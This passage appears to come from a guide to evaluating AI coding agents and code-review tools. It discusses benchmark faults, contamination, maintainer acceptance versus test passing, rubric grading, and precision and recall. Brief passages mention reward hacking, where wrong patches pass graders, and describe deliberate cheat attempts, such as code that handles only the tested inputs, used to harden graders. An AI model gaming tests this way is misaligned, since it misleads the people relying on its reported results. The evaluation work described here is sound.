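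A prompt is misleading if it specifies behavior that conflicts with what the tests require. In a SWE-Bench Pro task about tables of contents, the prompt shows one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden test requires two. OpenAI points out that a model following the instructions exactly would fail.

Low-coverage tests inflate scores, while the other three faults lower them. An audit that starts from failed attempts, as the February one did, will mostly find faults that lower scores. In July, the human reviewers named low-coverage tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

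Neither July figure covers tasks that the automated filter missed. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, together about two thirds of the benchmark. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, often to stop them running tests unrelated to the task, so the count doesn't show that two thirds of the tasks were unfair.

### How much a broken task can hide

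According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher rate is 587 of the 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, 219 are broken and 512 are sound. The pass rate on the sound tasks can't be calculated from the overall rate, because it depends on how many of the 587 passes were on broken tasks.

| Broken tasks passed | Sound tasks passed | Pass rate on sound tasks |
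|---|---|---|
| All 219 | 368 of 512 | 71.9% |
| 176, about the same rate as on sound tasks | 411 of 512 | 80.3% |
| 75 | 512 of 512 | 100% |

The true pass rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from about 72% to 100%. If *p* is the reported pass rate and *b* is the share of broken tasks, the lowest possible pass rate on the sound tasks is (*p* − *b*) / (1 − *b*), or zero if that is negative. The highest is *p* / (1 − *b*), or 100% if that is smaller. With 5% of tasks broken, a reported score of 80.3% would put the true rate between 79% and 85%, which is precise enough for most buyers. With 30% broken, a five-point lead of one model over another could come entirely from broken tasks.

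Results on the repaired benchmark indicate that many of the old failures were the benchmark's fault. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks whose instructions they had repaired. Every system tested on the old version had failed the same 18 of them, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. Across the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%. But that score may be inflated too, since the models could have seen the public fixes in training, and *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that wrong patches could still pass on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

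### Newer, private and commissioned tasks

Old public pull requests are plentiful and easy to collect, and anyone can inspect them, which is how outsiders found so many of their faults as test tasks. The alternatives lack some of these advantages, but the model is less likely to have seen their answers.

The simplest alternative is to use changes made after the model's training ended. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes a benchmark that continually adds new issues, and *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes one that marks a result as possibly contaminated when the issue is older than the model. The harness can also expose the fix, because some coding assistants build an index or "memory" of a codebase, which could contain the fix if built after it was merged. *A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation* (2026) therefore limits the tool to repository information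 available at a set date and takes tasks only from pull requests merged later.

Tasks that were new to one model may be in the next model's training data, so testers need new tasks for each model. Companies don't always publish when training ended, so a cautious tester can use only tasks created after the model's release. For a model released in early November, Larkfield would have about 300 usable pull requests by early December, not counting automated library updates. Recent tasks can still be unfair, because their tests come from whoever wrote the original change.

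Private code avoids the problem of age. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presented a benchmark built from production codebases that the company licensed from other businesses. In one task, a billing service is issuing invoices without tax. Some of the businesses using it set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and some charge no tax. Certain customers are exempt everywhere, and the invoice must still go out if the tax service rejects the address. The agent has to find out how the existing code handles these cases and fix the bug.

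Eight combinations of model and harness each attempted ten tasks eight times, for a total of 640 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code had the highest success rate, with 31 successes in 80 runs (38.8%), followed by GPT-6 Astra in Codex with 27 (33.8%). The same two models had scored 99.1% and 96.9% on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro.

Contamination may not explain all of that gap of some 60 points, because the tasks also differ in size, difficulty and how much the instructions spell out. The vendor Morph reports a smaller gap for Muse Spark 1.1, which scored 61.5% on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks and 51.5% on its private commercial ones, but the private tasks may simply be harder. Low scores do seem common on business code. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) tested agents on 43 production tasks from companies' established codebases, and the best system fully delivered 14.0% of them.

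Privacy makes such a benchmark harder to check. Specific Labs requires that an agent be able to find everything the grader demands in the request or the surrounding code and tools. That is the right rule, but SWE-Bench Pro also came with human-written requirements, and outsiders needed access to the tasks to show how often those requirements fell short. The sample is also tiny. One unfair task out of ten could lower every model's score by up to ten points, on top of the statistical uncertainty. The codebases belong to companies willing to license them, including an events app and a financial service, and may not resemble a hospital supplier's.

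Commissioned tasks keep the answers private and allow more control over fairness. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had freelance engineers from Toptal's network write 100 new requests for codebases they knew. The engineers couldn't use a bug that somebody had already fixed in public, and 76 of the tasks remain private. The requests are short, with a median of 148 words, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines. The engineers had to make tasks difficult by requiring reasoning, for example about a real trade-off or a convention that the agent could discover in the code. They couldn't do it by withholding a fact or by accepting only one implementation that the request didn't specify.

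Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 67.3%, counting partial credit. This score doesn't estimate how much ordinary work the model can do, because Vrdoljak and colleagues selected the final tasks for being hard for current models. The requests also reflect what 17 engineers thought would make a good test, unlike a company's old pull requests, which are work that somebody needed.

### Drawing and auditing a sample of one's own

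For a buyer with a private codebase, its own merged changes are usually the best source. The answers aren't public, the work is relevant by definition, and the people who can judge whether a task is fair are down the hall. Larkfield could prepare a test of a coding agent like this:

1. List every pull request merged in the past year and write down which kinds don't count. Larkfield excludes 1,200 of its 4,800 because a program opened them to update software libraries. It keeps changes that came without tests, though somebody will have to write tests for them, because dropping them would favour tidy bug fixes all over again. If the vendor's terms let it train on customers' code and Larkfield already uses the tool, only changes newer than the model are safe.

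2. Sort the rest by kind and draw at random within each kind. Larkfield has 2,160 small fixes, 1,080 features and 360 changes that cut across several parts of the product. It draws 40, 20 and 20, since a proportional sample of 80 would include only eight of the last kind. The final score then has to weight each kind by its share of the work. If the agent completes 80% of the fixes, 60% of the features and 20% of the cross-cutting changes, the raw average is 60%, but the estimate for Larkfield's actual work is 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 68%.

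3. Restore the codebase to the commit before each change and delete the later history. Ordinary web access can stay on, because the fix isn't on the public web. The company's own code server, chat and issue tracker are another matter, and the agent must not be able to find the finished change there.

4. Write the request from the original ticket. The pull request's description is a worse source because its author usually wrote it after solving the problem. Dan and colleagues have a good rule for filling gaps: if a hidden test checks some behaviour, the request must state that behaviour, but not how the original developer implemented it.

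5. Try the grading on known answers before any agent runs. The original change must pass, and an empty change must fail, as must one that only adds a comment. Vrdoljak and colleagues also tested many of their graders with a different correct solution, which had to pass, and with deliberate cheats, such as code that handles only the tested inputs, which had to fail.

6. Have two engineers read every task for the four faults, starting with missing details. When experts checked 30 of Meta's tasks, they rated six poor, and Shahidi and colleagues traced all five clearly wrong verdicts to requests that had left something out. For a random quarter of the tasks, Larkfield also asks an engineer who has never seen the change to implement it from the request alone. If her solution works and the tests reject it, the task is broken. At SWE-Bench Pro, reviewing 200 flagged tasks took 404 hours, or about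 two hours each, so Larkfield should allow at least 160 hours for its 80.

7. Repair broken tasks where possible and replace the others with new random draws of the same kind. Throwing out every vague request would leave an easier sample than the one Larkfield drew, so it records what it removed and why.

8. Freeze the tasks before scoring anything. Afterwards, reread a random selection of passes as well as failures, without knowing which tool produced them. If a task turns out to be broken, remove it for every tool and report the scores both with and without it. Larkfield also prepares 20 further tasks that no vendor sees, because the next version of the agent will probably arrive before the contract is signed.

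## Grading the code that is written

Suppose a coding agent has returned a patch for each of Larkfield's 80 fair tasks. Larkfield can grade the patches with automated tests, with engineers who know the codebase, or with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The same patches can score 20 or 30 points lower with one method than with another.

### What tests leave out

Tests take work to write, but once Larkfield has them, it can grade each new model for little more than the cost of running the model. Tests also normally give the same result for the same patch. But even tests without the kinds of faults that OpenAI found in its audits cover only what someone thought to check.

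Tests that an agent writes for its own patch need particular care. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' fixes for slow code. In most of the fixes that projects merged, the added tests also passed on the old code. Such tests can still catch a fix that breaks something, but they can't show that the code got faster.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the difference between passing tests and satisfying maintainers. It used patches written for SWE-bench Verified by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025). METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

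The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they were before each fix. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. They also reviewed 47 human patches, the original fixes that the projects had merged years earlier. METR told them that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches, even though the projects had previously merged all of them. The rejections therefore reflect differences between reviewers more than the quality of the code. The maintainers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so the disagreements were mostly about finishing touches.

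METR treated 68% as the best score anyone could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score was 34 / 68 = 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment, because every human patch passed the tests. Adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 points below test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

Maintainers rejected some patches for being verbose or ignoring the project's standards, and others for breaking other code or not fixing the reported problem, even though these had passed the tests. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also judged more of its test-passing patches to be functionally wrong. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 did substantially worse than Anthropic's models.

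### A firm gap and a weak trend

The 24-point gap has a standard error of 2.7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 30 points. That interval treats the 68% acceptance rate for human patches as exact, but with only 47 patches the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. METR's averages imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%. With those figures, the adjusted gap would still be 16 points if the true acceptance rate were 55%, and it would disappear only if the rate were about 40%.

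The gap appeared in each repository, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. METR got a similar result when it counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR had assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 such patches, covering 27 problems. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one problem.

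METR also found what it calls weak evidence that test scores rose faster than merge rates, which would mean that benchmarks overstate agents' usefulness more each year. The estimate is too uncertain to base a forecast on. The difference was 9.6 points a year, but with only five models and a standard error of 5.5, the interval runs from about −1 to 20 points. When METR kept only the models that were state of the art at release, which removed GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend went the other way.

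The size of the gap between the tests' results and the maintainers' judgments matters to forecasters. Some measure progress by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. For Sonnet 4.5, that length was about 50 minutes when tests graded the code and 8 minutes when maintainers did.

As METR says, these results don't mean that agents can't write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer normally revises a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers had no automated checks, because METR couldn't keep those running on such old versions of the code. They might also have recognised some of the human patches. On the other hand, METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The coding problems were small, with human fixes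 averaging about 17 changed lines. None of the models is from 2026.

### Merge decisions in live projects

Public projects make thousands of merge decisions about agents' work every week. Using these decisions avoids paying maintainers to review old patches, but merge rates depend on more than the quality of the code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that, among 33,596 agent pull requests, projects merged 83% of those from Codex and 43% of those from Copilot. This difference is poor evidence that Codex writes better code, because people use the tools for different jobs in different projects. Across all the agents, projects merged 84% of documentation changes but only 55% of performance improvements. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) lists failing tests and incomplete fixes among the reasons pull requests go unmerged, along with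 workflow and timing, which are unrelated to the code.

The choice of projects can reverse a comparison. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared human pull requests with agent-written ones that were not disclosed as such. Projects merged 87.4% of the agents' pull requests and 78.9% of the human ones. Within the same project, however, the agents' merge rate was 4 percentage points lower. The agents' apparent lead probably came from working more often in projects that merge nearly everything.

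Maintainers miss faults as well. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. If 10% of human changes needed a later fix, about 15% of agent changes would. When merged, the changes that later needed fixing looked nearly the same as the rest, so a stricter reviewer might not have caught them.

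### How FrontierCode scores a patch

A rubric is an attempt to write down a maintainer's judgment in advance, so that software can apply it to any number of patches. Lu and colleagues had the maintainers who built FrontierCode's tasks write the grading criteria too. Each task took more than 40 hours, so the 150 tasks took over 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Once that work is done, software can grade other models without a maintainer.

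Some of the criteria are blockers, meaning that the maintainer would refuse to merge a change that fails one. A blocker can concern correctness, speed, or edits to files that the task didn't involve. The other criteria, such as readability, only affect the score. A patch that clears every blocker and earns 80% of the available weight scores 0.8, while a patch that fails any blocker scores zero. The benchmark score is the average over all the tasks, so it can be lower than the share of patches that cleared every blocker, but never higher.

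FrontierCode uses ordinary tests where it can and language models to grade qualities such as style. Some of its methods deal with known weaknesses of tests. For example, the agent's own tests must fail on the original code, a rule that would have exposed the uninformative performance tests described earlier. Another check limits which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change. If a valid patch uses an unexpected function name, a language model adapts the test environment to it before the tests run.

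The quality control is thorough. The author of a task plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a wrong solution past the criteria, and Cognition also uses Devin to look for ways to cheat. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the original to check that it passes, and four more solutions that should score at different points between 0 and 100%. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the result. Lu and colleagues say that these checks cut errors by 81% compared with SWE-Bench Pro, but they apply the figure to wrongly accepted patches in one place and to all grading errors in another.

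### Scores, including Cognition's own

FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, is harder than version 1.1. Cognition says its tasks have 43% more blockers and its reference solutions change 89% more lines. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the agent has to find and fix both.

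Adding blockers lowers scores even if the models' work stays the same. Suppose a model clears any given blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will clear all of them in 70% of attempts if there are seven and in 60% if there are ten. Scores on the two versions therefore can't show whether a model has become better or worse, though they can show how models rank on each:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
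|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

Cognition sells a coding agent and trains models for it, so its scores for its own model are worth checking. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opened with SWE-2's score of 50.0% on version 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's score and at a much lower cost. Further down, the post reported that SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark that Cognition doesn't run. Less than seven weeks later, Cognition published version 2.0, and SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth of the eight models in the table.

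The drop seems to have occurred because version 1.1 was too easy to separate mid-ranking models from the leaders. It seems less likely that Cognition had trained SWE-2, perhaps unintentionally, to do well on the older version. SWE-2 beat Kimi K3, the model Cognition built it from, by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0, so whatever Cognition's training added carried over to the new tasks. Cognition also probably wouldn't have published version 2.0 if it wanted to flatter its own model.

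That is reassuring about one model, but outsiders can't check the others in the same way. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its scores from Cognition's leaderboard, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The models also ran in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin. Cognition reports each model's best score across its reasoning effort levels, which slightly favours models with more levels.

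### When a rubric deserves trust

Cognition has published one blocker that reasonable engineers could argue about. The task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, asks the agent to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the program. Some warnings run to several lines, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The screen shows the same text as it would if every line went through the function, but Opus fails the task because if someone later changed where the function sends its output, only the first line of those warnings would go to the new place.

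The criticism is fair, since the request was meant to put all warnings in one place, but a zero is harsh. In a real review, the maintainer would leave a comment, the author would fix the problem in a few minutes, and the project would merge the change. A one-attempt benchmark gives a patch that needs this small correction the same score as one that doesn't work at all.

Snorkel AI has a useful rule for deciding which requirements are fair when a request is short. A grader may test the requested behaviour, codebase conventions that affect how the program works, and general good practice to which there is "no defensible alternative". For instance, a web service that might return 20 million items has to send them in pages, even if nobody asked for it. The warning function is a borderline case under this rule.

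In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the patches that their own projects had once merged, so a rubric written by a single maintainer may partly reflect that person's taste. A stronger test of the whole rubric would be to give 30 patches that pass it and 30 that fail to a second maintainer of the same project, who hasn't seen the criteria. The rubric predicts what maintainers do if she accepts, for example, 20 of the first group and 4 of the second, but not if she accepts 15 and 13.

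Testers should also use the rubric to grade the original human changes that projects merged. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the merged change, partly because reviewers kept finding subtle flaws in the originals. The reference solutions may well be better as a result, but many of the merged changes might score zero, in which case "mergeable" would be the wrong word for what the rubric measures.

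An outside audit would help most, as it did with SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition has a good reason to keep the tasks private, which is to prevent models from training on them, but it could still show auditors a random sample under a confidentiality agreement.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

FrontierCode can't answer this question because its score combines correctness and quality. Snorkel AI reports them separately for Senior SWE-Bench, described earlier, where a "basic solve" passes the tests and a "tasteful solve" also meets the quality conditions. Dividing one by the other gives the share of working solutions that were also good enough:

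| Model | Basic solves | Tasteful solves | Share of working solutions that were tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |

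About 40% of working solutions from GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 met the quality conditions. For both companies' later models, the share has ranged from 56% to 69% with no clear trend. Newer models also solve more tasks, and the extra ones are presumably harder to solve neatly, so the models may have improved somewhat even though the share is flat. The gap in percentage points has hardly changed, from 24 for GPT-5.4 to 23 for Astra.

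Language models grade quality here, and their grades may not match maintainers' judgments. The pass mark is also low, at roughly anything better than a D. Judging by the table, newer models seem to write better code than those of early 2026, but a third or more of their working solutions still fall below a modest standard. Repeating METR's blind review with Opus 5.5 or Astra would test code quality better than another leaderboard would.

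### A grading procedure

Larkfield can get most of the benefit of METR's method in about a week. It first runs its tests on the agent's 80 patches. Suppose 56 pass. For a random 28 of those 56 tasks, Larkfield shows its reviewers the agent's patch, and for the other 28 it shows them the change it originally merged. The random split makes the two sets of tasks about equally hard, and no reviewer sees two answers to the same task. Larkfield also includes eight of the agent's patches that failed the tests, to check whether the tests were unfair. That makes 64 patches, or eight for each of its eight senior engineers. At half an hour per patch, the reviews take 32 hours in total.

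No engineer reviews a change that they originally wrote or approved. Someone outside the test removes names, dates and tool signatures and rewrites each description in the same plain form, because agents' descriptions are easy to recognise. The engineers don't see the results of the hidden tests, but they do see those of Larkfield's ordinary automated checks, which METR's maintainers lacked. They accept each patch or request changes, give their main reason and estimate how long any fixes would take. Finally, they guess whether a person wrote the patch. If they guess right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed, and their verdicts may partly reflect what they think of AI.

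Suppose they accept 21 of the 28 human patches and 14 of the 28 agent patches that passed the tests:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's patches that pass the tests | 56 / 80 | 70% |
| Human patches that the engineers accept | 21 / 28 | 75% |
| Agent's test-passing patches that they accept | 14 / 28 | 50% |
| Agent's acceptance rate, adjusted | 50 / 75 | 67% |
| Estimated mergeable share of all tasks | 70% × 67% | 47% |

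Larkfield still has to weight these results by kind of work, as it did when it drew the tasks. The sample is also small. The engineers accepted human patches 25 percentage points more often than the agent's, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 1 point to 49. If they reviewed both versions of all 56 tasks, with a different engineer for each version, and the rates held, the interval would narrow to about 8 to 42 points. The extra reviews would take another 28 hours, which is worth doing if the purchase depends on the answer. The human patches are included only to show how strict the reviewers are. They had already been through one review, so this isn't a fair comparison of people and the agent.

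Larkfield then sends the comments on the 14 rejected patches back to the agent and has the same engineers judge the revised versions. If 10 become acceptable, the agent mostly needs a reviewer, but if only 2 do, it needs someone to take over the work. Larkfield should report the acceptance rates before and after revision separately, because only the first shows what the agent can do without a senior engineer's help.

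Larkfield can also turn the engineers' reasons for rejecting patches into a rubric for grading the agent's next version. It should try the rubric on patches from outside this test, since a rubric written to fit these verdicts will agree with them.

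## Testing a code reviewer

Larkfield can run a coding agent's patch against tests and get the same result every time, but it has no equivalent check for review comments. Five good reviewers may leave five different sets of comments on the same pull request, and no test suite can determine which comments were warranted.

Testers usually make do with a list of the faults in each pull request, which they call the ground truth. Some call the entries golden comments. They count how many listed faults the tool found and how many of its comments match nothing on the list. The second count is hard to interpret, because an unmatched comment may be wrong or may point to a real fault missing from the list.

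*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) showed how incomplete these lists can be. It started with 391 issues that human reviewers had raised on 200 open-source pull requests. Six language models then reviewed the same changes, and 80 engineers checked the models' comments, which added 1,114 valid issues for a total of 1,505. If a tool's comments were drawn at random from the longer list, they would all be valid, but only about 26% would match the original list. Even the longer list contains only what the reviewers and six models noticed, so a valid issue that they all missed would still count against a new tool that found it.

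### Precision, recall and F1

Recall is the share of the known faults that a tool finds. Vendors often call it the catch rate. Precision is the share of the tool's comments that are correct. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A tool that finds every fault but is right in only 1% of its comments has an F1 of about 2%, whereas the ordinary average of its precision and recall is just over 50%.

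Suppose a company's pull requests contain 100 real faults, and each correct comment describes a different one:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 30% |
| Precision | 20% | 70% |
| Comments | 250 | 43 |
| Wrong comments | 200 | 13 |
| Faults missed | 50 | 70 |
| F1 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

Tool A is the better purchase, despite Tool B's higher F1, if one missed fault is worse than about nine wrong comments. Tool A finds 20 more faults than Tool B but makes 187 more wrong comments, or 9.35 for each extra fault (187 / 20).

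*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at the Chinese technology company Tencent, reports that developers there spent 10 to 20 minutes inspecting each alarm from conventional bug-finding programs. At that rate, each extra fault that tool A finds requires between an hour and a half and three hours of wasted reading. That is probably worthwhile for Larkfield if the fault double-books dental patients, but not if it misaligns a button. An AI reviewer's comments may be quicker to check, because they usually come with an explanation. At two minutes each, the wasted reading per extra fault falls to about 19 minutes.

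Real tools can differ even more than these invented ones. On AACR-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 39.9% precision and 10.1% recall when it worked as an agent in Claude Code. When it saw only the change and its description, it had 8.7% precision and 42.9% recall. For every 100 issues on the list, that is about 25 comments in the first setup and 490 in the second. Despite this difference, the F1 scores are close, at 16.1% and 14.5%.

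### Whether to favour precision

OpenAI chose precision for its own code reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that people stop using a safeguard if it is slow or noisy, however good it is technically. They therefore accepted somewhat lower recall in return for comments that developers would trust. In their view, a comment is worth making when this quantity is positive:

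P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The last term covers harm that the calculation for tools A and B left out. Besides wasting time, a false alarm makes developers less likely to read the next comment. If they ignored two fifths of tool A's comments, it would catch only 30 faults, the same as tool B, and they would still have 150 comments to read. Under the formula, a correct comment can also be a bad one. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a personal research notebook, where a true report may not be worth anyone's time.

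The argument applies only when people read the output. When OpenAI uses automated checks to train models that write code, it tries to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerates false alarms, because no developer has to deal with them.

*RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark of security scanners, makes the opposite case. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed, so a missed flaw can cost far more than a false alarm, and F1 treats precision and recall as equally important. RealVuln proposes scores that give recall more weight. The general formula is:

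Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 2, recall gets four times the weight of precision, and tool A overtakes tool B by 0.38 to 0.34. With β = 3, recall gets nine times the weight, and tool A leads by 0.43 to 0.32. These differences come only from the weighting, so anyone who quotes an F-score should be able to explain why they chose theirs.

RealVuln acknowledges that developers lose trust in a tool when more than roughly 30% of its reports are false, but treats this as a problem of usability, not security. It seems to be a security problem too if developers stop reading the warnings. But companies can require developers to read them. In Tencent's data, 76% of the alarms were false, yet developers inspected them all, and a second person checked the ones they dismissed.

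Precision is therefore a sensible default for comments that developers can ignore, and recall matters more for payment or login code that someone has to check anyway. Vendors also have a commercial reason to prefer precision, because customers see every wrong comment but may never learn what the tool missed.

A tool can ease the trade-off by putting its most important comments first. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that, for bugs people had discovered only after merging, Claude Opus 5 caught 36% with its first comment, 55% within its first three, 64% within five and 69% within ten. A team can use these figures to decide how many comments its developers should read.

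### Human review comments as ground truth

The easiest ground truth to get is what human reviewers wrote at the time. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) contains 350 pull requests with human comments and tests eight models on 100 of them. GPT-5.2 sorted the models' comments into three categories. A "confirmed" comment raised the same issue as a human reviewer, a "plausible" one was accurate but raised something no human had mentioned, and a "fabricated" one was false or referred to code the model hadn't seen. The "plausible" category is a good way to avoid treating every unmatched comment as a mistake.

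When given the change and a short summary, the models found 21% to 31% of the issues that people had raised. DeepSeek V3, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each found about 30%. Mistral Small, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found 21% to 26%. The share of fabricated comments ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 42% for Llama.

These figures are weak evidence about current tools, because all eight models are now old and none could explore the codebase. Kumar also asked the models for four to six issues per pull request, which limited recall wherever people had raised more.

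In Kumar's test, adding surrounding code and outlines of the tests made all eight models worse overall. But Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the repository and run code. The results probably differ because GPT-5 could look for what it needed, while Kumar's models got a fixed selection of text.

The bigger weakness of human comments is that most aren't about bugs. Yang and colleagues sampled 8,639 review discussions, after removing very short ones and those started by bots, and only 865 passed a filter for genuine bugs that somebody then fixed. The rest included questions, naming preferences and requests for tidier code. Some of those comments are what a team wants from a senior engineer, but their absence from a tool's review may just reflect different preferences.

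### Past bugs, replayed

A bug that somebody later fixed is better evidence of a fault than a reviewer's opinion. To turn such a bug into a test, the tester finds the last pull request before the fix that changed the same lines, restores the code to its state at that time, and asks the tool to review the pull request without telling it that there is a bug.

The lookup is sometimes wrong, because the last person to touch a line may only have reformatted it. Yang and colleagues used this method for part of their benchmark, CRBugBench. They had a language model check 1,168 such pairs of fixes and pull requests, and it kept 736. After further filtering, the researchers read 40 bugs from the finished benchmark and found that 37 were real and possible to detect in review.

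Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, published in November, used bugs from SWE-bench Verified. They kept 174 of its 500 problems, each traced to a single pull request and judged detectable by a language model. They tested four models, first with one pass over the change and then with a loop in which the model criticised and revised its own review. They also tested Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer. The table gives the results with self-criticism for the four models, averaged over three LLM judges (language models that score another system's output):

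| Reviewer | Known defects found | Comments judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 13.4% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% |

Judging a code reviewer by whether people like its comments can be misleading, because the comments don't show which defects it missed. More than three quarters of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, but it found only about 14 of the 174 defects.

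*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the benchmark published in March, calculated precision as the share of all comments that identified the known bug. That formula penalises a tool for correctly reporting a different bug. The new version replaces precision with usefulness, which is fairer but depends more on the judge's opinion.

The best systems' score of about a third on CR-Bench-v2 should also be reported with its date, because stronger models exist. None of the four models tested could use tools or run code. On CRBugBench, which has 1,000 tasks from public projects, GPT-5-mini found 33.4% of the bugs that people had discovered after merging, almost the same as its CR-Bench-v2 score, while Claude Opus 5 found 64.2%. The bugs and harnesses differ, so GPT-5-mini's similar scores may be partly luck, but the results suggest that a better model would score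 much higher on CR-Bench-v2.

Opus 5 found 71.9% of bugs within its first five comments when the count also included bugs that people caught before merging. Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older, found 47.7%. Scores fell by up to 25.5% on 800 tasks from two large company codebases. Reviewers could see 46% of the public bugs from the changed lines alone, but only 23% of the company bugs. A buyer like Larkfield should therefore expect a lower score on its own code than on a public benchmark.

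A tester also has to decide what counts as finding a bug. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SecPRBench, a collection of 265 code changes that had introduced or failed to remove real security flaws in software such as Firefox. The researchers confirmed most of the flaws by running the same attack on the code before the change, after it and after the repair. A tool got credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw. The eight models tested found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with results too close to rank. In 68% of the misses, the model had commented on a file that contained the flaw but had given the wrong explanation. A benchmark that scored only the location would have counted those misses as successes, though a developer who followed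 the comment might have fixed the wrong thing.

### Injected bugs

Testers can also put bugs into correct code themselves. They then know exactly what is wrong, can make as many examples as they like and don't have to worry that a model has seen the fix in training. A simple program can create bugs by swapping one operator for another, or a language model can write subtler ones.

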